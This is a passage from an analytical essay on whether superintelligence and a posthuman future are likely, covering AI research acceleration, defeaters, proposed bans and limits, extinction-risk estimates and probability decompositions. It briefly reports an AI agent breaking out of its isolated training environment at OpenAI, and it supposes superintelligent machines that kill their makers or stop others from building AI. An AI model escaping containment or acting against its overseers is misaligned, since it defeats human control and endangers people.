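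Thorstad argues that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. The best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but computers did not become 33 million times more intelligent. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and the search for oil.

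How serious this is depends on the scale used to measure progress. Chess and Go programs are rated on the Elo scale, where every 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Chalmers concedes that his own argument succeeds on some measures of intelligence and fails on others, such as a logarithmic one. It would be more useful to know how much extra research a better system gets done than how fast its "intelligence" grows, but transistor counts and chess ratings don't measure research output.

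Thorstad's remaining reasons are physical constraints and bottlenecks. Chips overheat if too much energy goes through them, factories cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times the width of an atom. Such constraints can slow growth. Chalmers accepts that most feedback loops in nature run out of resources, but expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+. Software improvements also need no new factories, at least at first, but they do need experiments, so bottlenecks are the more immediate threat.

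### Can extra researchers replace computing power?

If nine-tenths of a process can become arbitrarily fast and the last tenth can't speed up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. In AI research, the slow part may well be experiments. Researchers test most ideas by training models, and a company that suddenly had a million AI researchers would still have the same number of chips.

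In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses a common economic formula in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally:

research speed = √(labour × compute).

With the same chips, a hundred times as much labour makes research only ten times faster. Doubling the quality of the software therefore speeds up research by a factor of only √2, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1/2) times as long as the last. Progress accelerates, as an explosion requires, only if *r* is above 2. If *r* is 1.5, each doubling takes 12 percent longer than the last, whereas it would take 21 percent less time if research sped up in proportion to labour.

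A rough estimate of *r* for AI software is too uncertain to show whether it is above or below the threshold of 2. Ho and colleagues found that the computation needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, which is 2.6 doublings of efficiency. The world's stock of AI computing has grown 3.3-fold a year, or 1.7 doublings. If computing for experiments grew at the same pace and the number of researchers doubled every year, then research input doubled about 1.4 times a year under Cotra's formula. That makes *r* 2.6 / 1.4, or about 1.9, just below the threshold. But Ho and colleagues' range runs from no gain to a fiftyfold gain a year, so *r* could be anything from 0 to about 4.

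Better data on hiring and experiments would narrow that range but leave other problems. Training that uses less computation is not the same as better research, and an average over past years may be too high for the future if researchers found the easiest efficiency gains first. The value of *r* would also have to fall as software approached the minimum computation that a task requires, so an explosion could start and then fade.

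The formula may be too optimistic, because it lets labour substitute for computing power without limit. Suppose a project spends half its time on thinking and programming and half on waiting for training runs. If labour becomes ten times faster, the project takes 55 percent of the original time, a speed-up of 1.8 times rather than the formula's 3.2. Even infinitely fast labour would only double the pace, because the training runs would still take as long.

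However, waiting time isn't fixed. Good researchers choose more informative experiments, stop hopeless ones early and write code that uses chips more efficiently, so a large enough speed-up in labour might also reduce the need for computing power. But small experiments can't replace all the large ones because, as Davidson has explained, some methods show their full benefit only at scale. The best evidence on how these effects balance would come from a company that had used AI to greatly increase its research labour, and some evidence of this kind is available as of late 2026.

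### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining internal data on computing, staffing and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewing about fifteen employees. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the rate of the preceding year and a half, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, but thought other factors had probably influenced the initial speed-up in late 2025.

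Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the tests give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. METR suggests that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic may tune its models to tests less than its competitors do. Only the first explanation would mean that the estimate of 1.9 is too high. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, where AI may be improving fastest.

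Outsiders can't check the most important part of the case. METR's evaluators disclose in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding bears directly on the dispute over computing power, but Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

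Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer from METR's figures that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Simple arithmetic gives the same answer, since progress has risen by 0.9 times its former rate, and 80 percent of that increase is 0.72, which brings the total to about 1.7. The result surprised them because, less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up this large by November 2026 was less than 4 percent in even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model. They therefore moved their forecasts much earlier.

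Doubling the pace of overall progress would require speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Capability depends on training compute as well as software, so Cotra estimates that software would have to improve two to three times as fast. Under the square-root formula, that takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times. In informal polls on Anthropic's Slack, staff said that AI made their work about twelve times faster, which Cotra notes is surprisingly close to the estimate.

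### What caused the speed-up?

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, doubts that the researchers' work has sped up so much. Tadepalli calculates that if the speed-up were even sevenfold, Anthropic should prefer losing 98 percent of its researchers, or 91 percent of its computing power for experiments, to losing its best AI models. Few researchers would agree to either trade. Someone who finishes a week's work in a day with AI may honestly report a fivefold speed-up, even if the rest of the month goes no faster.

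In May, METR (2026) itself criticized this kind of evidence when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report. It objected to the small sample and framing of a staff survey, and noted that people find it difficult to give calibrated answers to such questions. Experiments have problems too. A METR study in early 2025 found that AI made experienced programmers 20 percent slower. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to measure the effect of newer tools, in which many programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Their absence probably made the measured benefit too small. The old result is therefore weak evidence about late 2026, and there is no reliable new one to replace it.

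OpenAI asked its researchers about trade-offs instead of multiples. Tadepalli reports that the median researcher would give up 30 percent of the team's computing power, or 40 percent of its staff, to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2, a model about a year old. Tadepalli converts these answers into a speed-up of about 1.3 for labour and only 1.10 to 1.12 for overall progress. The comparison understates the total effect of AI because people with GPT-5.2 already had a lot of help. The answers also come from a different company. Tadepalli thinks the true effect was probably larger, but not by much.

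Tadepalli offers another possible cause, which is more computing power for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but not in the amount used for experiments, and companies have good reason to give more chips to researchers who become more productive. In a model that Tadepalli borrows from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, doubling the computing power for experiments relative to its trend makes progress 1.24 times as fast. The size of AI's contribution then depends heavily on which of METR's estimates of the total speedup is right. If the effects multiply, a total of 1.9 leaves a factor of 1.5 for AI and everything else, while a total of 1.4 leaves only 1.13, close to what the OpenAI survey implies.

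New training methods can produce a similar acceleration even if AI does none of the research. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of four capability measures, apparently because of reasoning models. Such a change in method may raise the rate of progress once, while feedback from AI that does research could raise it repeatedly.

OpenAI's data on its own research show both rapid improvement and large gaps. Its November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates that in October its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex programming tasks on the systems that run models for users. In a September report with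 the same main title, OpenAI warned that research has many potential bottlenecks, so overall progress probably won't keep pace with the amount of code or the number of experiments. People still chose the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

AI is probably already speeding up AI research, since even Tadepalli's low estimate is above 1. A speed-up of 1.7 would be remarkable, but it wouldn't by itself show that the feedback is strong enough for an explosion. If AI suddenly multiplies a company's research labour, progress jumps whatever the value of *r*. If *r* is low, the jump then fades as the easier ideas run out, and Cotra points out that AI's contribution would have to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. One year of data isn't enough to tell the start of an explosion from a large but temporary boost. A series of such measurements could be enough, especially if it included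 how much computing power went into experiments.

### Superhuman research and everything else

Even if the feedback is strong and AI becomes far better than people at AI research, it might not become superhuman at everything. Chalmers distinguishes an ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, from other abilities people care about, such as doing science or making peace. An explosion in the self-amplifying ability spreads to the others only if they are correlated with it, and in machines they may not be.

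Tadepalli thinks this is the main point in dispute between people who expect superintelligence soon and people who don't. METR's assessment is evidence that AI can help automate AI research, but it has no bearing on whether the resulting systems would master other fields. An AI researcher can train a model, test it and get the result within hours or days. A system learning to run a company or treat a chronic illness may have to wait years to find out whether a decision was good, and thinking faster wouldn't shorten that wait.

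Chalmers replies that the correlation can be indirect. A brilliant designer of AI doesn't have to be wise or good at medicine, as long as it can design another system that is. People learn medicine from far fewer examples than current AI systems use, so better learning methods must be possible. A superhuman AI researcher would be good at finding them. It might also build simulations to replace some of the slow trials.

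This reply makes it likely that superhuman AI research would eventually lead to superintelligence in Bostrom's broad sense, but it doesn't show that this would happen quickly. Some facts about bodies and societies aren't in any existing data and have to be collected. If collecting them took thirty years, a forecast of superintelligence within a year or two of automated AI research would be badly wrong, while Chalmers's "within decades" could still be right.

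## What could prevent a posthuman future if superintelligence is feasible?

People who could build a superintelligence might decide not to, or a disaster might stop them first. Even if they build one, it might destroy civilization, or people might use it to keep their lives much as they are.

### Motivational and situational defeaters

Chalmers assumes that people who can do something will do it if they are motivated enough and circumstances are reasonably favourable. A defeater must therefore affect either their motives or their circumstances. Motivational defeaters include loss of interest and deliberate prevention by law, by withholding money or by military force. Situational defeaters include disasters and shortages of energy or money. A ban is a circumstance for a researcher who wants to continue, but Chalmers classes it as motivational, presumably because society as a whole has decided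 against the research.

A defeater can arise before human-level AI exists or at any later point on the way to superintelligence. Once there are systems more intelligent than any human, their motives could also be a defeater. Their designers might make them unwilling to create successors, or the systems might realize that doing so isn't in their interest. The systems might also be able to stop everyone else from trying.

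Chalmers thinks defeaters are a more serious obstacle to a singularity than diminishing returns or other limits on what intelligent systems can do. He thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational, but finds it far from obvious that there will be any defeaters at all.

### Does "absent defeaters" make the argument empty?

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument in New York. In an article published by IEET, a think tank on the ethics of technology, he complains that every premise and the conclusion hold only "absent defeaters". When someone asked what a defeater was, Chalmers reportedly said more or less any obstacle that humans or nature could put in the way of AI development. Pigliucci concludes that, without a classification of defeaters, the argument amounts to "X is true (unless something proves X not to be true)."

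In Chalmers's published paper, which came out after the talk, a defeater is only something that keeps intelligent systems from *using* their ability to create others. The criticism would be fair if the term covered anything that stops superintelligence from arriving. But a lack of ability doesn't count as a defeater, and it would make Chalmers's argument wrong. Suppose that rich and peaceful societies tried hard to build a superintelligence for five centuries and failed because each improvement was harder than the last. Chalmers's conclusion would then be false, and he could not save it by calling the difficulty a defeater. The paper also supplies the classification that Pigliucci found missing.

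Part of the criticism still holds. It is true by definition that people will build what they can build unless a defeater stops them, so the argument's only substantive claims are about ability. The argument doesn't show how likely defeaters are, and Chalmers says that considerations internal to AI can't settle this. Someone could consistently be 90 percent sure of superintelligence absent defeaters, think there is a 70 percent chance of a lasting defeater, and give superintelligence a probability of only 27 percent (0.9 × 0.3).

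### The argument that someone will build it

Vinge thought that no defeater of the motivational kind could last. In his view, automation gives such an advantage in business, war and even art that a country that forbids it only ensures that somebody else gets it first. AI Impacts reaches a more cautious conclusion by adding three steps to its argument that superhuman AI is feasible:

8. Superhuman AI would be very valuable, because it could do most human work better or more cheaply.
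9. So there will be large incentives to create it.
10. Since it is feasible and there are strong incentives to create it, somebody probably will.

Step 9 doesn't follow from step 8 alone, because people have little incentive to create something valuable if all the value goes to others. AI Impacts expects the developers of superhuman AI to keep a substantial part of the value, as the makers of commercial software do. It still calls the step "relatively uncertain", because social or legal penalties could cancel the incentive. Technology companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI in 2026, which is good evidence that they expect to profit from it. Step 9 is therefore better supported than it was in 2022, although new laws could still change the incentives.

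Governments also have an incentive to develop AI because they fear each other. When Chalmers asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the United States might prevent the creation of AI because of the risks, the consensus was that it would not, because prevention would only make it more likely that a foreign power got there first. *The Singularity - Overview and Framework* (2012), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, claims more generally that people will probably create any technology that is feasible, offers a strategic advantage and rewards those who create it. In his reply to critics, Chalmers calls it "probably inevitable" that someone will eventually produce an unconfined system more intelligent than humans.

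People have said the same about technologies that never arrived. In *the myth of technological inevitability*, the political scientist Dave Karpf recalls the excitement about human cloning after scientists in Edinburgh cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996. President Clinton declared a moratorium on federal funding. In 1998 Richard Seed, who wanted to clone people, said, "Cloning is inevitable. If I don't do it, someone else will." Almost thirty years later, nobody is known to have cloned a person.

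Cloning is a counterexample to the slogan that whatever can be done will be done, which the chip executive Andy Grove endorsed in the same year. It is weaker evidence against AI Impacts's argument, which requires a strong incentive. A cloned baby is of little use to a company or an army, and most people who want children have easier ways to get them. A better test would be a technology that people held back even though it was very valuable.

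### Four difficulties for a lasting refusal

Bostrom identifies four problems with predicting that humanity will permanently refuse to develop technology beyond some level. Enough people would have to turn against research that now seems unstoppable. Their opposition would have to become a policy that prevented every country and underground movement from continuing the research. The policy would have to last for tens of thousands of years or more. And whatever brought this about would have to avoid producing a posthuman condition, as worldwide mind control might.

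Refusing only superintelligence would be easier, because most research could carry on, but it would leave the other routes to a posthuman future open.

Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, studied whether such refusals happen by examining geoengineering (deliberate changes to the climate), nuclear power, and human challenge trials, in which researchers infect volunteers to test a vaccine or treatment. According to AI Impacts' *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, people did not pursue these technologies, or pursued them more slowly, although hundreds of billions to trillions of dollars were at stake.

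These cases show that enough opposition can arise. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that geoengineering would be worth between $1 trillion and $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century, and dates resistance to it from 1974 or 2006. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) finds that some countries accept net costs of billions or tens of billions of dollars a year, and thousands or tens of thousands of deaths, to avoid nuclear power. But the incentives differ from those for AI. Whoever paid for geoengineering would receive only a fraction of its benefits, which would be spread over the whole world, whereas the developer of a superintelligence could sell its services directly. Countries without nuclear power can burn gas instead, but there might be no substitute for superintelligence.

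Opposition to nuclear power never became global. Some countries embrace nuclear power, some reject it, and others have regulations that make new plants too expensive. Geoengineering and human cloning come closer to a worldwide refusal, and neither required a world government. But a country can give up cloning without fearing those that continue, whereas giving up superintelligence might leave it at the mercy of a country that didn't. Biological weapons are a more worrying precedent, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty that banned them and then secretly ran a huge programme to make them.

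None of these cases can show that a refusal would be permanent. Even if resistance to geoengineering began in 1974, it has lasted 52 years, and ten thousand years is almost 200 times as long. Suppose ten countries are able to build a superintelligence and each has an independent 95 percent chance of keeping a ban for a century. The chance that all ten keep it is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60,

and the chance that all ten keep it for ten centuries is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent. This may be too pessimistic. Countries that can inspect each other's data centres have less reason to cheat, and a ban that has lasted for centuries may become a custom that nobody thinks of breaking. The calculation does show that a refusal can be likely to last for a lifetime and still be very unlikely to last for a thousand years.

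The remaining difficulty is that enforcing a ban might itself transform human life. Nora Belrose and Matthew Barnett, who both write about AI, worry that a long ban on AI progress would need a global police state, because research could move to countries with fewer rules and better algorithms could eventually let people build human-level AI on a personal computer. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* replies that these fears haven't come true for other technologies that governments have restricted. The reply is convincing for a ban of a few decades, particularly while the most capable models need huge data centres that are hard to hide. It is less convincing for longer bans. If the computation needed for a given capability kept falling sixfold a year, the amount that inspectors had to detect would shrink about 60-million-fold in a decade. A ban would also have to restrict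 research on algorithms, which is harder to inspect than chips.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has proposed building an "AI Nanny", a machine somewhat more intelligent than people that would prevent anyone from building other such systems until the risks were better understood. Chalmers objects that a nanny is harder to build than an ordinary AI system of the same intelligence, so somebody would probably build a more intelligent ordinary system first. A worldwide project with far more resources than any other might avoid this, but Chalmers doubts that countries could coordinate it, and a single breakaway project could ruin the plan. Even a successful nanny would face Bostrom's last difficulty, because a world policed by a machine more intelligent than any human is already post-human in Vinge's sense.

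### Proposals for limits in late 2026

In 2026, several AI developers and governments called for some form of restraint. The proposals would mostly delay superintelligence, though some could become a refusal to build it if nobody ever worked out how to make it safe.

On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable a superintelligence may become relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, and that developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by how well models predict text, and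 basing the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what the models do. But the company doesn't specify where that threshold lies, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that ignored the rules.

The education researcher Stephen Downes (2026) calls *People must remain in control of the future* a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is roughly right if good safeguards are achievable, because every limit would then eventually be lifted. If they aren't, the limits would stay in place, and Altman and Brockman do say that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Competing companies probably wouldn't keep to this without an outside enforcer. OpenAI says it has at least paused before, suspending work on its strongest models for a time in September after an agent broke out of the isolated environment where the company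 was training it.

Limiting machine intelligence relative to human intelligence also wouldn't keep the human condition as it is. If drugs or brain implants made people much more intelligent, the limit would rise too, and civilization could pass Bostrom's cognitive threshold without anyone breaking the rules.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" on AI development on the same day. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic has put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help improve later ones. These are short delays. If it took twenty more generations of models to reach superintelligence, the 14-day waits would add 280 days in total.

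The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, also called on 30 November for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Such an agreement would allow a superintelligence that people could control. It would amount to a ban only if control proved impossible and countries still honoured the agreement after learning that.

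The most detailed plan is *AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo and Lifland. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. AI research becomes public, so that each country can see what the others are doing and enforce the rules, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. They then advance slowly together and deliberately build superintelligence in 2040. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026), who present the plan as a recommendation rather than a prediction, wrote that superintelligence would have arrived ten years earlier if the two governments had not acted.

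A delay of this kind could make a posthuman future more likely. Suppose a rushed superintelligence has a 20 percent chance of destroying civilization, a careful one has a 10 percent chance, and other dangers carry a 1 percent risk during the ten-year delay. Civilization then has an 80 percent chance of surviving if people rush and about an 89 percent chance (0.99 × 0.9) if they wait. The same delay would rule out superintelligence in a forecast that ends in 2035.

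### Disasters that come first

A disaster prevents a posthuman future permanently only if civilization never recovers from it. Bostrom thinks that even an all-out nuclear war between Russia and the United States would be unlikely to cause extinction. He also imagines a disease that kills everyone who catches it. Humanity could survive even if 95 percent of people died, as long as some groups isolated themselves in time. The remaining 5 percent would be about 400 million people today, twice Bostrom's estimate of the world population in the year 1. Research would stop for generations and could then resume with whatever books and machines were left.

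Chalmers mentions global war and an accident with nanotechnology as disasters that could end technological progress before human-level AI arrives. AI systems could also cause a disaster before they become superintelligent, for example by helping somebody design a dangerous virus. The chance of a disaster coming first depends partly on how long this dangerous period lasts, so a drawback of any plan to delay superintelligence is that it allows more time for a disaster to happen.

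People disagree about how harmful a delay would be. Some supporters of rapid progress fear that a world without advanced AI would destroy itself or sink into tyranny anyway. AI Impacts considers various such dangers in *Muddling Along* and finds that none comes close to a 50 percent chance of causing death or dystopia within a hundred years. If that is right, civilization can wait for some decades without great risk, though small risks would still add up over a much longer delay.

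In the symposium on Chalmers's paper, the philosopher Jesse Prinz suggested that beings who are simulating our world might destroy us before we build something that could threaten them. If superintelligence is likely to arise, he argued, then superintelligent beings have probably already created many simulated worlds, and simulated people may far outnumber others, so we are probably simulated ourselves. Chalmers has some sympathy with the premise that we might be simulated, but he expects superintelligent beings to run millions of simulations at once and collect the results at the end. They would not be watching most of these worlds, and they might have reliable ways to keep the inhabitants from getting out, so they would have little reason to interfere. Nobody knows anything about the motives of such beings, so neither argument can support a definite probability.

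Prinz adds that we may destroy ourselves in more ordinary ways, through disease, weapons or damage to the environment. Chalmers replies that this is compatible with his conclusion, which holds only if there are no defeaters. The objection therefore doesn't refute his argument, but the probability of a posthuman future remains open because it also depends on how likely defeaters are.

### What could follow superintelligence

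Chalmers argues that once superintelligence exists, the outcome may depend largely on its values. It could help people live for centuries, kill them and take their place, or protect a society that has chosen to stay as it is. Whether each of these is a posthuman future depends on how "posthuman" is defined.

| Outcome | Posthuman in Bostrom's sense? | Post-human in Vinge's sense? |
|---|---|---|
| People live for centuries with help from a superintelligence | Yes | Yes |
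| Machines replace humanity and found a civilization of trillions of persons | Yes, if they continue our civilization | Yes |
| Machines replace humanity, but none of them is a person | Doubtful | Yes |
| A superintelligence protects people who live ordinary lives | Doubtful | Yes |
| A superintelligence kills everyone and then stops working | No | Only while it works |

Bostrom doesn't count turning into something else as extinction, so whether humanity goes extinct depends largely on which successors would continue it. Uploaded people clearly would, since they would remember their human lives. Chalmers also expects systems based on human brains to keep the basic values of the people they came from. A machine that learned from human writing and then killed its makers is a harder case. It would inherit human knowledge and languages, but a conqueror can also take these from the people he destroys,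 so inheriting them may not be enough to continue humanity.

Even if the machines count as successors, they would have to be persons to meet Bostrom's threshold of a trillion persons. His thresholds for lifespan, intelligence and suffering are also about people. Machines without any inner life could build factories across the galaxy and meet none of these thresholds. Someone could argue that such a world is posthuman under Bostrom's last criterion, which covers any change as profound as the others, but it would be odd to describe a world with nobody in it as a condition that civilization had reached.

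Whether replacement would be good or bad doesn't affect whether the future is posthuman. Chalmers thinks it would plausibly be bad from a human point of view, but sees a case that it would be good from a neutral one if the value of a life depends on intelligence and complexity.

A society that chose to keep the human condition would face fewer of Bostrom's difficulties after superintelligence than before it, because a superintelligence could detect forbidden research anywhere in the world and enforce the rules for as long as it kept running. But people might not want this. They and their descendants would have to turn down treatments for ageing that the superintelligence could easily provide, for thousands of years. Separate communities might choose ordinary human lives, as some religious groups do now, but the rest of the world could still become posthuman.

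An invented example shows how much the definition matters. Suppose that, once superintelligence exists, there is a 60 percent chance that people survive and pass Bostrom's thresholds, a 15 percent chance that machines replace them and build a civilization of persons, a 20 percent chance that people keep ordinary lives under a superintelligent protector, and a 5 percent chance that everything is destroyed. The probability of a posthuman future is then 60 percent if it has to include humans or their descendants, 75 percent if machine successors also count, and 95 percent if the presence of a lasting superintelligence is enough. People who agree on the probability of each outcome could therefore still give answers 35 percentage points apart.

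### Estimates of extinction risk

Bostrom collected several early estimates. In 2002 he wrote that it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster, with no time limit, below 25 percent. In a 2003 book, the astronomer Martin Rees gave humanity no better than even odds of surviving the twenty-first century. Leslie's 1996 estimate was 30 percent for the next five centuries. These figures are not directly comparable because they cover different periods and because Bostrom's definition of an existential disaster includes any event that permanently and drastically limits the potential for desirable development, even if people survive.

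More recent estimates often concern AI alone. In 2023, the blogger Scott Alexander put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at about 20 percent, according to AI Impacts' *Muddling Along*. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate of more than 10 percent within a decade but judged current models to be low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. A constant risk of 10 percent per decade would add up to about 65 percent over a century, but the estimate shouldn't be extended this way if most of the danger is concentrated around the arrival of superintelligence, as someone who expects it soon may think.

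Other forecasters give much lower numbers. In a large forecasting tournament held in 2022, the median expert on extinction risks put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6 percent. The median "superforecaster", a person with an excellent record on questions that resolve within a year or two, put it at 1 percent. Both groups answered before the AI progress of the past four years, and the superforecasters' record may not carry over to an unprecedented event. The higher estimates may be too high, since alarmed people publish more of them, as Bostrom warned.

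An estimate of extinction from AI also needs two adjustments before it can help answer whether superintelligence would lead to a posthuman future. First, it usually includes the chance that nobody builds a dangerous system. Someone who puts the chance of extinction from superintelligence at 20 percent and the chance that superintelligence will exist at 80 percent must put the chance of extinction, if superintelligence exists, at 0.2 / 0.8, or 25 percent. Second, the estimate covers the death of human beings, which civilization could survive. If machine successors count as posthuman, some of those 25 percentage points belong to posthuman futures, but few people who publish extinction estimates say how many.

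## What probabilities have people reached?

Hardly anyone has published a probability for a posthuman future. Most published figures are for something that might lead to one, such as machines that can do every job. They also come with deadlines and conditions that people often leave out when quoting the figures.

### Nielsen's range of reasonable answers

Nielsen (2011), in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, is an exception. Nielsen, a physicist, took three events from Vinge's essay:

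- A: within 100 years, people build computers of at least human intelligence.
- B: those computers rapidly and repeatedly improve themselves until they are far more intelligent than people.
- C: this transforms the world beyond recognition and begins the "post-human era".

C can happen only if B does, and B only if A does, so

P(C) = P(C|B) × P(B|A) × P(A).

Nielsen looked for the range of values that a reasonable person could defend for each factor, not for the correct value. He ruled out values near zero or one because nobody understood brains or machine intelligence well enough to be that sure. People are overconfident even about simple things. In a 1960 experiment, people who were completely certain that they could spell a word got it right only 80 percent of the time. Giving event A a probability of 0.01 would require deep insight into how human thought differs from computing, while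 0.99 would leave too little room for an unknown obstacle or for a major regression of civilization, which Nielsen thinks has at least a few percent chance of happening within a century.

| Position | A | B, given A | C, given B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest reasonable | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2% |
| Lowest moderate | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.2% |
| Highest moderate | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 51% |
| Highest reasonable | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 73% |

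Nielsen rounds these to between 0.2 and just over 70 percent for reasonable people, and between 1 and 50 percent for moderate ones. Someone who took the middle of each reasonable range would get about 14 percent. Nielsen cares most about the bottom of the range. Even a determined sceptic ends up at one in 500, which he thinks is already close to a serious possibility.

Since 2011 the evidence has changed most for event A. A probability of only 0.1 or 0.2 for human-level AI by 2111 is hard to defend now that AI systems help to prove famous conjectures. Raising that probability to 0.9 and leaving the others unchanged lifts the lowest result from 0.2 to 1.8 percent, while the highest stays at 73 percent. Most of the remaining disagreement is therefore about B and C. METR's findings at Anthropic are relevant to B, but C is a claim about the whole world, and Nielsen gives no reasons for his range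 for it.

The formula also covers only one route. A posthuman future that came gradually, or through medicine, or after 2111 would add to the total.

### Ten steps to transformative AGI

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated a much lower probability for a different event. They wrote the paper for a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The contest's judges put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043 at between about 10 and 45 percent. The contest defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call this "transformative AGI" and interpret it to mean that such systems are already in large-scale use by 2043.

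They split the event into ten steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming that the earlier ones succeed. The last column below gives the overall probability if that step were certain and the other nine estimates stayed the same.

| Step, by 2043 | Probability | Result if certain |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% | 0.7% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans | 40% | 1.0% |
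| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 2.5% |
| People invent cheap, good robots and produce them at scale | 60% | 0.7% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 0.9% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.6% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.4% |
| Wars don't derail progress | 70% | 0.6% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.4% |
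| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% | 0.4% |

Multiplied out,

0.6 × 0.4 × 0.16 × 0.6 × 0.46 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.004,

or 0.4 percent.

The cost of computation matters most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that a brain performs between 10²⁰ and 10²¹ operations a second, and that computers in 2023 were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient. They expected hardware to improve no more than a hundredfold within 15 years. Computers would still fall short by a factor of about a thousand, so AGI would have to run on a thousandth of the brain's computation or less. They were 80 percent sure that AGI's requirement was within a factor of 10,000 of the brain's. On a bell curve with that spread, the chance that AGI needs a thousandth or less is about 17 percent, close to their estimate of 16 percent.

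The chance of avoiding all five possible derailments is 38 percent, but even if avoiding them were certain, the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 would be only 1.1 percent.

### The ten steps at the end of 2026

Some of these steps, especially the one about cost, look much easier than they did in 2023. At 10²⁰ operations a second, a brain would perform 10²⁶ operations in under twelve days. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than that to train, and running a trained model for an hour takes only a tiny fraction as many. Yet such models write large programs and help prove theorems. So for at least some intellectual work, the brain is a poor guide to how much computation a machine needs, and the probability of the cost step should be far higher than 16 percent. It should remain below 100 percent because nobody knows what it would cost to do the work that AI still does badly.

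The algorithms have also improved, though the best models' mistakes on easy visual questions suggest that something is still missing. Fast learning is harder to judge, because practising on many problems at once helps with programming but much less with work whose results take years. Success at proofs and programming is also little evidence about robots.

The chip and power step depends partly on the cost step. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought manufacturing would be easy if AGI needed about 100,000 silicon wafers and nearly impossible if it needed a billion. If AGI needs less computation than they feared, it also needs fewer chips. The world's AI computing capacity has also grown quickly since 2023.

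No war, pandemic or depression has stopped AI development so far. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 60 percent chance that none would over about twenty years. If the risk is spread evenly, the chance for the remaining sixteen years is about 66 percent, which hardly changes the result. They expected the risk of war to rise as AGI came closer, so even this small increase may be too large. Their 70 percent estimate for regulation still looks reasonable, now that several governments and AI companies are discussing limits.

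Generously treating the first three steps as certain would raise the result from 0.4 to about 10 percent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that level hard to exceed without unreasonable assumptions. If cheap computation also made the chips and power step certain, the result would rise to 23 percent, well inside the judges' range.

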